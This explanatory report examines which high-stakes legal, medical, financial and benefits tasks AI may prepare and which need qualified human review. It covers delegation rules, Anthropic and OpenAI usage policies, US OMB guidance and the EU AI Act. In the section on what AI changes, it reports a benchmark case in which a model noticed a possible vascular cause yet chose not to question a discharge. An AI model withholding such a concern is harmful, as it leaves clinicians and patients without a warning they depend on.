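# AI in high-stakes professional work: which tasks it may prepare and which need qualified review

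## Preparing, recommending, deciding and signing off

Professional work is high-stakes when its result can seriously affect someone's legal rights, health, finances, employment, benefits or security. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and government caseworkers do much of this work, and many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of it, such as summarising a file or drafting a letter. Their employers have to settle which parts AI may prepare, which parts a person with the right training must review or decide, and what to call the resulting document. Some people divide the work by how much harm an error would do, and others by the kind of task, who will answer for the work, or how well the AI system has performed in tests.

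Much of the disagreement concerns four acts that people in offices tend not to distinguish. Preparation is the work that comes before a judgement on a case, such as sorting sources, building a timeline or drafting for someone else's review. A recommendation is a proposal about what to do or conclude in a particular person's case. A consequential decision is one that seriously affects a person in any of the six respects above. Sign-off is the act by which a named person takes responsibility for a document or decision.

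Suppose a client who lost her job wants to sue her employer. A paralegal, a trained assistant who is not a lawyer, prepares the case by putting two years of emails in date order. The lawyer reads them and recommends that she accept the employer's offer. The client decides, because the claim is hers, and the lawyer signs the papers that go to the court. In a hospital, a nurse collects the blood results, a junior doctor recommends sending the patient home, and a senior doctor decides and signs the discharge, often within the same minute. In an audit, where outside accountants check a company's books, a junior matches invoices to the ledger, and a manager proposes that the company has overstated its revenue. The partner in charge decides what opinion the firm will give and signs it.

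The boundaries between these tasks are easy to cross. Noting that the June letter is missing is preparation, but adding that the appeal is weak because of it comes close to a recommendation. Documents also carry status labels such as "draft", "approved", "privileged" or "professionally reviewed". Anyone can type a label, but whether it is true depends on what people did beforehand.

### Delegation before AI

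Professions had written rules for delegating work to less qualified helpers long before AI. Under the American Bar Association's *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018), a lawyer may give a paralegal almost any task that lawyers normally do, unless a law or professional rule forbids it. The lawyer remains responsible for taking on the client, for setting the fee and for any legal opinion the client receives. A 1967 opinion quoted in the guidelines allows a lawyer to delegate work on the condition that the lawyer "vouches for it to the client". To do that, the lawyer has to check that the paralegal has the background for the task, give instructions, follow progress and review the finished product. A federal court in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer after a paralegal failed to serve a subpoena on the parties to a case, because he had neither made sure she was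 trained nor supervised her properly.

States still disagree about which tasks a paralegal may do, even though the rules are old. Georgia's supreme court treated closing a property sale as the practice of law, which a paralegal may not do. Connecticut and Florida let a paralegal handle a closing without a lawyer present, as long as the paralegal gives no legal advice.

Medicine varies how closely it supervises doctors in training. In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) oversees the training of residents, who are qualified doctors still working under supervision. Its *Guide to the Common Program Requirements* (2025) makes the attending physician, the senior doctor on the case, ultimately responsible for the patient and describes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is present for the key parts of the encounter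 or watches by video. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is immediately available. Under oversight, review takes place after the care. New residents start under direct supervision and gain authority as they show ability against set criteria. The guide also warns against supervising capable residents so closely that they don't learn to act alone, and against rotating supervisors too quickly for them to learn what a resident can do. Payment rules also encourage supervision. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, generally pays for a resident's service when a teaching physician was there for its critical parts, according to CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns, and Residents* (2024).

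Auditors have a stricter deadline for review. PCAOB's *AS 1201* (2010), a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires supervisors to finish reviewing the team's work before the firm releases its report. The partner must review enough of the documentation to determine whether the significant judgements were sound and the evidence supports the conclusions, but need not reread every worksheet. How closely supervisors check the work depends on the risk of a serious misstatement and the junior's skill.

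The AI prepares the work, and a qualified person supervises it and is responsible for the result. A qualified person has the training to judge the output in its field, and a licence where the law requires one. Their review is meaningful only if they have the sources, enough time, and the authority to change the result.

### What AI changes

A paralegal has a job and a reputation to lose, and a resident could lose the chance of a licence, but an AI system has nothing comparable at stake. This is a reason not to give AI a paralegal's role and leave the rest of the arrangement unchanged. The lack of a licence is not, by itself, such a reason. Paralegals have no law licence either, and the comments in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) note that such assistants are "not subject to professional discipline". An office can stop using an AI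 system, but the people who relied on it remain responsible.

Human helpers also have a duty to speak up, and the audit standard requires each team member to bring serious concerns to the right person. An AI system may fail to do this even when the concern appears in its own reasoning. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) on realistic assignments from healthcare and finance. In one, an urgent-care clinician asks for an interpretation of the blood results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The chart also records neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which can be signs of a torn artery. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the cause might be in the blood vessels, then reasoned "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and found the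 discharge reasonable.

Supervisors often judge work partly by how polished it looks, which is a much less reliable guide when AI produced it. In another of these tests, a furniture retailer asked whether to pay for an expansion. xAI's Grok 4.6 produced cash-flow forecasts for three sites and recommended one new store, financed by debt that appeared to stay within the lender's limit. But the existing-store forecasts behind that advice had added customer returns to sales for five stores instead of subtracting them. With the error corrected, the loan exceeds the limit. Better models do not make such errors easier to spot. The technology news site The Decoder, in *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, described tests in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could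 be found only by combining several sources.

*New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help*, an essay from Stanford Law School, predicts that using AI to draft court papers will move the bottleneck from drafting to review. In its example, a fictional rural legal aid office with two lawyers uses AI to interview tenants facing eviction and draft their papers. The office's clinic goes from about 15 tenants to 70 on a single Friday, though these numbers are also invented. Elsewhere, the essay allows a lawyer 20 minutes to review and adapt each set of drafts. At that rate, 70 tenants need more than 23 hours of lawyers' time, and two lawyers working an eight-hour day have 16.

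Finally, agents can act. In another of the essay's scenarios, a system at a health clinic drafts a patient's answer to an eviction claim, offers a lawyer's review as an option, and may file the answer with the court itself. Once filed, the answer has legal effect even if no one has read it, whereas a paralegal's draft isn't filed until someone signs it.

### Six kinds of consequence

The health and finance harms below would have occurred if someone had relied on an AI answer in the DAYJOB tests. The legal rights, employment and security cases are illustrations.

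- Legal rights: a summary gives the wrong deadline for answering an eviction claim, and the tenant loses the chance to defend the home.
- Health: a surgeon cuts into a wound on the advice of an AI-written transfer summary, although the chart suggests a rare skin disease that surgery can make worse.
- Finances: a firm that prepares the reports for a new client's investment fund sends the client figures that overstate one holding by $25.7 million, because someone entered a price in South African cents as if it were in rand.
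- Employment: an employer dismisses a nurse for false timesheets after reading an investigation summary that left out her manager's email approving the hours.
- Benefits: an agency wrongly stops a disabled person's Supplemental Security Income, a US payment for people with low incomes. According to RecentlyHeard's *Social Security Unraveling*, the maximum in 2026 is $994 a month.
- Security: an analyst accepts a summary of server logs that omits one unfamiliar login, and an intruder goes on reading the addresses of people in a women's shelter.

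### The benefit appeal

In a hypothetical case that combines several of these harms, an agency has stopped a disabled tenant's benefit. The file holds 60 pages of letters, and the tenant has 14 days to appeal. If the appeal fails or is late, the tenant loses the income and perhaps the home.

Two people use AI on the same file. A caseworker at the agency has to work out whether its decision should stand. An adviser at a legal aid office, which gives free legal help to people who cannot pay, has to help the tenant contest the decision. The adviser may not be a lawyer. The American Bar Association notes that US law lets paralegals represent clients directly in some administrative proceedings, though a supervising lawyer remains responsible for their work.

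Both uses are realistic. LSC's *Why is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster than Other Legal Professionals* describes a May 2025 survey of 112 legal aid professionals, which found that 74% of their organisations already used AI. Common applications included summaries, legal research and translation, according to LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025). On the agency side, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects benefit claims for review. The department told IBTimes UK that its staff make every decision on these claims (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

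The work on the tenant's file has nine steps:

1. Sort the letters.
2. Build a timeline.
3. Find the legal test that the tenant has to meet.
4. Pick out the important letters.
5. Draft the appeal or, at the agency, the reply.
6. Estimate the prospects.
7. Decide: the tenant, whether to appeal; the agency, whether to restore the benefit.
8. Sign.
9. Label the document.

People disagree about how many of these are preparation.

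### How capable AI is now

AI comes close to expert quality when someone spells out the task in full. *GDPval* (2026), a test built from the work of people in 44 occupations, found that the best models approached industry professionals in the quality of their work. However, its prompts specify much of the task. Finley and colleagues counted an average of 337 words per request in its public set, and three-quarters of the tasks come with at most one reference file.

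The tasks in DAYJOB are closer to a caseworker's file. The average request is 49 words long in healthcare and 81 in finance, and comes with 20 or more files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. DAYJOB estimates that the average task would take a professional 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 in finance. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion on an expert's checklist, which typically has about 50. The strongest of 30 model configurations in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

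That standard is severe, and the paper gives no pass rate for human professionals. The agents also could not ask questions, whereas a junior surely would. If meeting 90% of the criteria is enough to pass, Claude Opus 5.5 passes on 62.4% of attempts in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. But every criterion counts the same, so an attempt can meet this looser standard while missing the one fact that should have changed the outcome.

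Researchers at Handshake AI and McGill University asked investment bankers to judge AI output on tasks that junior bankers do. The bankers would not have sent a single output to a client as it stood, The Decoder reported in *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. They judged that 41% of the outputs needed major rework and 27% were unusable, but more than half of the bankers would still use AI output as a starting point. The models in that test are now several releases old. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found a similar split between preparation and finished work in financial modelling, where agents were good at extracting data but weak at producing something a client could rely on.

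There is less evidence for legal work. The research firm SemiAnalysis released a test called GDPx in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero on the legal and finance tasks. The finance example involves about 2,000 files, so a model that fails it may still do well with 60 pages of letters.

All these figures go out of date quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, which tracks paid freelance projects such as design and data analysis, the share of projects that the best system completed at professional quality rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators set those scores. When the researchers tried an AI judge instead, it rated one model's work almost three times too high. DAYJOB also uses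 an AI judge, but one that checks specific statements against the files, which leaves less room for inflated scores. Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of attempts at DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, about a third of Opus 5.5's rate.

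## The view that the consequence sets the boundary

Sorting work by the harm an error could do to a person gives an organisation a stable rule. A missed appeal deadline harms a tenant equally whichever model caused it, while a rule based on test scores would need rewriting with every new model. The organisation can also often foresee the harm before it chooses any software, because its past mistakes and complaints show what goes wrong. It can then assign its few qualified reviewers to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

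Sorting by task alone can also miss large differences in stakes. A translation error in an office's opening hours wastes somebody's afternoon, while one in an asylum interview may end in deportation. In *Updating our Usage Policy*, Anthropic justified extra safeguards for some uses on similar grounds, saying that certain decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise.

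### Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses the company's Claude models, from individuals to businesses that build products on them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's review of the changes. It places conditions on recommendations in eleven areas:

1. Legal: advising someone on their rights or on what to do in a legal matter, or preparing legal documents for them to sign or file.
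2. Medical: diagnosing, recommending or changing a treatment, or interpreting a person's symptoms or test results.
3. Finance: recommending specific investments to a person, advising on their taxes or preparing their tax return.
4. Credit: approving, refusing, limiting or closing a loan or credit line, or scoring someone for that purpose.
5. Insurance: pricing or cancelling a policy, or deciding a claim.
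6. Housing: approving or ranking applications, ending a tenancy or starting an eviction.
7. Employment: screening, hiring, promoting, evaluating, disciplining or dismissing people, or setting their shifts and pay.
8. Education and credentials: choosing applicants, grading exams that determine admission or a licence, or finding a student guilty of misconduct.
9. Healthcare access: setting priority on a waiting list, or deciding who is eligible for care.
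10. Public benefits and services: deciding eligibility or the amount, including suspending or ending a benefit.
11. Legal status and adjudication: deciding or recommending the outcome of a civil case or an immigration or asylum claim.

A qualified person must review such a recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before an organisation uses it to carry out a decision. Anthropic accepts either training or experience in the field as a qualification, but the reviewer must also hold a licence where the law requires one. An experienced benefits adviser without a law degree could qualify wherever the law lets non-lawyers handle appeals. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy. The review has to be meaningful, but the policy sets no minimum time for it and does not require the reviewer to open the source documents.

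Organisations must also clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or who is the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it, but they do not need to name the model. If an agency used AI in deciding to stop the tenant's benefit, it should say so in its letter to her, which gives her a reason to ask whether anyone read the file.

Review is not enough for some uses. Anthropic bans the use of its models to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, such as whom to arrest or how long to imprison someone. Where Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the machinery and stop it at any time. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a controller independent of the model.

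Anthropic's conditions do not cover much of the work on the tenant's file. They exclude internal drafting, research, summarising and analysis, unless the result is itself the recommendation someone delivers. They also exclude general information, such as explaining a law without applying it to a particular person. AI can therefore sort the letters, build the timeline and find the legal test for the adviser or the caseworker without qualified review. An estimate of the tenant's prospects is internal analysis while it remains a note for the adviser, but it becomes advice on what to do in a legal matter once the adviser passes it on to the tenant.

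Drafting can also fall on either side of the boundary. A memo about the appeal for the adviser's own use is internal drafting. The appeal is a legal document for the tenant to sign, so a qualified person has to review it before she receives it. The two texts could be almost identical, but the tenant signs only the appeal, and the agency can hold her to what she says in it.

The exclusion for internal work can let harmful errors through review. If the AI-written timeline leaves out the June letter, the person who reviews the appeal may never learn that the letter exists. The tenant can then lose as much as she would from bad advice. Anthropic places the check at delivery and relies on the reviewer to catch earlier errors.

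Where the law allows, Anthropic waives prior review for recommendations "wholly favorable to the individual" in four situations: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify. An agency could therefore use Claude to restore the tenant's full benefit without a caseworker's prior review, but a caseworker would need to review a decision to restore only half of it.

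### From advice to consumers to decisions about people

Anthropic used to draw the boundary elsewhere. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), businesses that used Anthropic's models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice needed a qualified professional to review the content first. The company also banned automated decisions about people's employment, housing or credit. By August 2025 it allowed employment-related uses with safeguards, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) applied those safeguards only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses.

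That limit did little for people who never see the output. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants and shows the ranking only to its managers. An applicant can lose the job because of a ranking that no consumer has read. The 2026 policy covers this case because its conditions depend on what the recommendation concerns rather than on who reads it. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company described its changes to the high-risk requirements as a clarification, but they look more like a new duty for an employer like this one.

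The policy is part of a contract between Anthropic and its users. Anthropic can warn a user who breaks the rules, or limit or end their access, but a rejected applicant has no remedy under the policy. Marks & Clerk doubt whether contract terms are enough without government regulation, and ask how Anthropic's safety teams will stop breaches in practice.

### OpenAI's rule on actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers decisions, submissions, transactions and any other step that materially affects someone's safety, rights, use of essential services or similarly important interests. Of the twelve areas OpenAI gives as examples, nine overlap with Anthropic's: law, medicine, insurance, finance and credit, jobs, housing, education, migration and essential government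 services. The other three are critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and a combined area for police work, intelligence and national security.

The previous version, from OpenAI (2025), covered high-stakes "decisions" in much the same areas. The change to "actions" matters most for AI agents. Suppose the tenant has decided to appeal and an agent files the papers for her. Under the new wording, a human has to review the filing because it is a submission and fixes the grounds on which she appeals. Under the old wording, an office could have argued that the agent decided nothing. Anthropic reaches a similar result through different reasoning. A qualified person must review the appeal before the tenant signs it. Sending it afterwards needs no further review, because that only carries out a decision she has already made.

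OpenAI asks less of the reviewer. Its rule on high-stakes actions requires a human but does not specify qualifications, so the tenant's own reading of her appeal might count. Under a separate rule, anyone who builds or offers a tool that gives others tailored advice needing a licence must appropriately involve a licensed professional.

OpenAI also makes no exception for favourable outcomes, so an insurer that used its models to pay claims automatically would need human review whenever the payment materially affected the customer. However, OpenAI is more permissive than Anthropic on police work. It can approve law enforcement uses case by case, provided the customer preserves human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions.

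### The US federal test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, has its own test. In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis" for certain decisions or actions. These are the ones with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

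- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the category replaced two earlier ones, one for AI that affected people's rights and one for AI that affected their safety.

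OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI output is a principal basis for what the agency does. They include diagnosing patients, screening applicants for federal jobs and determining whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. Translation is on the list only when the response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision or action, which would include translating the asylum interview but not the opening hours. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. Human oversight alone does not rebut it, because a use can be high-impact with or without oversight.

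The label brings duties well beyond reviewing each output. Agencies must test the system before deploying it, assess its impact in writing, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and collect feedback. When appropriate, they must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum doesn't exempt favourable decisions. But, like Anthropic's policy, it gives members of the public no rights of their own.

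Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these safeguards or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some met the deadline, others reclassified uses and a few appear to have missed it. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and rated 12% high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In another 110 cases, they decided that a use on OMB's list was not high-impact after all. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including a tool that summarises clinical data, according to Government Executive (2026).

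Many agencies relied on the words "principal basis" when they rebutted the presumption. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. She thinks this is much easier to determine, because high-impact systems often work by informing a human.

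In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interpreted the same words in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, although OMB's definition still controls. These uses include summarising applicants' documents and proposing whom to reject for lacking the minimum qualifications. OPM reasons that an official supplies the justification for the decision if they read the whole application and would reach the same result from the source documents. If officials merely approve the AI's output, or repeat its reasons for rejecting someone, OPM would treat the use as high-impact.

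Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome and still escape the label. He told FedScoop, in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that the guidance on assessing applicants was the most striking example. A rejected applicant loses the same job whether or not an official read the file, so the label would still apply under a test based only on consequence. OPM instead makes the label depend on how good the human review is. Without the label, an agency does not have to carry out OMB's impact assessment or test the tool before deployment, though OPM still expects agencies to check the accuracy of screening tools by sampling. An official who reads every application in full gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

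### A classification by severity and reversibility

These rules identify high-risk work but do little to rank the tasks within it. An organisation can rank them by asking four questions about the worst plausible error in each task. The typical error is a poor guide because a system that usually makes small mistakes may occasionally make a disastrous one. Anthropic similarly recommends that users who connect its models to machines consider the range of possible outcomes, the extent of the harm and how much control they keep.

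1. How severe is the harm? Minor harm is an inconvenience, or a loss that the person can easily absorb. Serious harm is the loss of income, a job, a home or a legal right. Grave harm is death, lasting injury or loss of liberty.
2. Can anyone reverse it? An agency can pay missed benefits later, but it cannot give back a flat that the landlord has let to someone else.
3. Who bears it? An organisation is freer to take risks with its own money than with the income of someone who had no say in its choice of software.
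4. Can that person appeal? An appeal helps only if they learn of the decision and can reach someone with the power to change it before the harm becomes permanent.

The answers lead to one of three treatments:

- **Spot check:** AI may finish the task, and staff check a sample. This suits minor harm, and losses that fall only on the organisation.
- **Full review:** AI may recommend, and a qualified person reviews every output before it takes effect. This suits serious harm to someone else, provided that it is reversible and the person has a working appeal.
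- **Human decision:** AI may gather material and draft, but a qualified person reaches the conclusion from the sources. This suits grave harm, and serious harm that is irreversible or that the person cannot appeal in time.

The table applies the classification to one task for each kind of consequence.

| Task | Worst plausible error | Reversible? | Who bears it, and can they appeal? | Treatment |
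|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights: draft a tenant's answer to an eviction claim | The answer omits a good defence and the tenant loses the home | Rarely, once someone else has moved in | The tenant; an appeal may come too late | Human decision |
| Health: order a specialist's waiting list | An urgent patient waits for months and the illness becomes incurable | No | The patient, who may not know their place on the list | Human decision |
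| Finances: lower a customer's credit limit | The customer cannot pay for an urgent car repair and loses a week's wages | Yes, the lender can restore the limit and compensate the customer | The customer, who can complain on receiving the notice | Full review |
| Employment: reject applicants who lack the minimum qualifications | A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job | Yes, until the employer fills the post | The applicant, if the employer gives notice and reconsiders on request | Full review |
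| Benefits: stop a disabled tenant's benefit | The tenant loses the income and then the home | The income, but perhaps not the home | The tenant, who has 14 days to appeal | Human decision |
| Security: give a contractor access to a women's shelter's address records | A violent former partner obtains a resident's address | No, nobody can recall a copied address | The residents, who would not know | Human decision |

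Some of these treatments depend on how the organisation runs its process. If the agency keeps paying the tenant until it has heard the appeal, the tenant need not lose the home because of a wrong decision, and full review is enough. If an employer fills the post before applicants can object, the screening task needs a human decision instead of full review.

The security task shows a gap in lists of areas. The other five tasks fall within Anthropic's eleven areas, but none of the areas covers granting someone access to a computer system. OMB lists control of access to government facilities and to the IT systems people use to get benefits, but its rules bind only federal agencies. OpenAI's list could cover the shelter's decision, because the decision affects people's safety and the twelve areas are only examples. An organisation that relied on Anthropic's list alone could let an agent give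 out the addresses without review.

Blocking access is different from granting it. If software locks a contractor's account after a suspicious overnight login, the contractor may lose some working time, but the administrator can unlock the account in the morning. Waiting for approval would leave an intruder with access until then. OMB notes that requiring human approval is impracticable where a safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm, though the agency must still settle who oversees the mechanism and is accountable for it.

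### Trivial and grave tasks in the same field

One objection to a single rule for a whole field is that a field such as healthcare includes both moving a physiotherapy appointment and setting an insulin dose. The rule would either waste reviewers' time on appointments or leave doses without enough checking. Anthropic avoids most of this problem by listing acts rather than industries. Its medical area covers diagnosis and treatment, and a separate exclusion removes business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific person. The EU's AI Act also combines a list of high-risk areas with exemptions for some narrow tasks.

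The objection still has some force, because Anthropic's employment area requires the same qualified review for changing a worker's hours as for dismissing them. The four questions can distinguish the two, since a manager can easily reverse a shift change. But starting an hour earlier may be trivial for one worker and leave another without childcare. An employer that wants only to spot-check shift changes should let workers object before a change takes effect.

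Small tasks can also affect many people. If AI drafts a job advertisement that requires an unnecessary degree, every applicant without one is disadvantaged, even though the AI never assessed any of them. OPM therefore treats drafting qualification requirements as high-impact unless officials validate them against the job's duties before use. It applies similar caution to software that checks a hiring file for missing documents. An official must verify any flag that would remove a candidate, and the absence of a flag cannot replace a certification the official has to make.

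Sorting work task by task requires many more judgements than sorting it by field, and the people who make them may prefer ratings that require less review. FedScoop reported that several federal agencies revised their lists around the April deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from particular uses. The new ratings were not necessarily wrong, since some of the old ones may have been too cautious. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination and its justification, where the law permits, so that outsiders can dispute it. A private organisation could have someone outside the team that wants to use the tool decide the rating.

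### Wrongly favourable decisions

Anthropic's waiver for favourable decisions relies on the difference between wrongly taking away a benefit, which may lead to the loss of a home, and wrongly granting one, which leaves the recipient better off, at least at first. Review also delays money that a family may need for rent. Skipping it for straightforward grants gives caseworkers more time for refusals.

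But a wrong grant can harm the recipient later. Suppose the agency restores the tenant's benefit by mistake, pays the 2026 maximum of $994 a month for a year, and then demands the money back. The tenant owes $11,928 and has already spent it on rent. A wrong grant can also harm other people. If a treatment programme has 40 places and gives one to someone who is not eligible, an eligible patient is left without a place.

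Anthropic keeps the waiver narrow enough to avoid some of these harms. It excludes loans, where an approval can leave someone with a debt they cannot repay, as well as jobs and housing, where choosing one applicant usually means rejecting another. It applies to medical coverage only if a clinician has already ordered the care. An agency can reduce the remaining risk by promising not to recover money it paid through its own mistake. The loss then falls on the agency, so a spot check is enough.

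It is harder to tell whether a decision is wholly favourable. Suppose the AI restores the tenant's benefit at $700 a month when she is entitled to $994, because it counted wages from a job she has left. The agency's records show a grant. Anthropic's waiver does not cover a reduced amount, but nobody will know the amount is too low until someone repeats the calculation. The tenant loses $294 a month without the review an openly reduced award would have received. The agency could catch many such errors by having a caseworker review every award lower than the previous payment or the amount claimed.

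## The view that the task sets the boundary

The tenant could lose her home over a misfiled letter or a bad legal argument, so almost every step in her appeal has the same worst outcome. Sorting the steps by consequence therefore gives little guidance on which ones AI may do. Sorting them by task means asking what the AI's output contributes to the judgement. A list of her letters by date helps a caseworker find things, while a note that the June letter proves nothing supplies part of the judgement itself.

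This distinction holds across fields. Putting records in date order is much the same work in a hospital, a bank or a visa office, so an organisation can teach all its staff one rule. Staff can often apply it just by looking at the output, whereas estimating the worst plausible harm requires knowing something about the tenant's savings, health and landlord. The rule also leaves qualified people more time for the steps that need their judgement.

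This view is difficult to apply because clerical tasks can contain judgements. Suppose the file holds two copies of a letter and the software deletes one as a duplicate. If the agency stamped the date of receipt only on that copy, the software has deleted the proof that the tenant replied on time.

### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains the most detailed legal version of this view. The Act does not bind the tenant's agency, which is American, but a European benefits office could hold a very similar file.

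Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses within each area, and a system intended for one of them is normally "high-risk". For public benefits, this covers systems intended for use by a public authority, or on its behalf, to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the Act makes no exception for favourable decisions.

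The Act allows high-risk systems but attaches extra duties to them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must reduce its risks, document it, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it and tell people that it uses AI in making decisions about them.

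Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if it performs only certain kinds of task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how. The part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The text was still a draft in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). A software vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

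The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Systems placed on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems for public authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

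### The four exempt kinds of task

A provider can claim the exemption if the system's purpose is one of the following:

- A narrow procedural task: the AI changes the format or arrangement of information without judging it. An example is sorting school applications by the grade the child would enter.
- Improving completed human work: someone has finished a piece of work and reached a result, which the AI refines without changing the substance. It might match each conclusion in a decision to the evidence for it.
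- Detecting patterns in past decisions: the AI compares completed decisions with earlier ones and points out deviations. It must not replace or influence a decision unless a person properly reviews the case, including the evidence behind the original decision.
- A preparatory task: the AI indexes, searches, translates or links material before the assessment begins.

The procedural and preparatory exemptions overlap, but a procedural task may also take place during the assessment, provided that it is clearly limited.

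A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is safe. However, the European Commission interprets all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of a general test that the system must not materially influence the outcome of the decision. An output has that influence if it affects the substance of the decision. General information for the official usually passes the test, but a recommendation or an evaluation of the particular case does not.

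The guidelines contain many pairs of examples in which a small change to the task moves a system into the high-risk class.

| Work | Can be exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the documents in a visa application | Putting them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" | Marking them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Supplying the law on a benefit | Citing the relevant provisions and internal guidelines | Recommending whether to grant it |
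| Answering a caseworker's question | Stating the applicant's age | Answering a legal question about that applicant's eligibility |
| Comparing an applicant's statements | Highlighting word-for-word differences | Labelling a difference as a credibility concern |
| Checking an application | Flagging an incomplete form | Flagging signs of fraud for investigation |
| Editing a finished decision | Correcting the grammar | Adding legal grounds |

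The fraud flag subjects a claim to extra scrutiny and delay, though it may look like preparation because it refuses nothing and a caseworker investigates the claim. If the agency held back the tenant's payment during an investigation, she could miss her rent even if the caseworker eventually found nothing wrong.

The order of the work can also change the classification. If a judge has already drafted a judgment, an AI system may compare it with the case file and list factual questions that the draft appears to miss. The European Commission treats this as improving completed human work, as long as the system does not suggest the answers. A system that writes the draft judgment is high-risk, because the judge has not worked through the case before seeing the system's contribution.

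Summaries are harder to reconcile with the test. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits, even though the summary serves as a basis for the decision. Every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to leave out is close to marking it "less useful". The Commission addresses this by requiring the caseworker to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption therefore depends partly on whether the caseworker does so, which the provider cannot control. The provider can include the requirement in the instructions, but a caseworker with forty files may read only the summaries.

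### Why adding a human does not lower the class

Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory, as with the medical summaries. But the European Commission says that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, and a tool that recommends whether to pay a benefit has the same purpose whether or not a caseworker approves each recommendation. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to remove them from the class.

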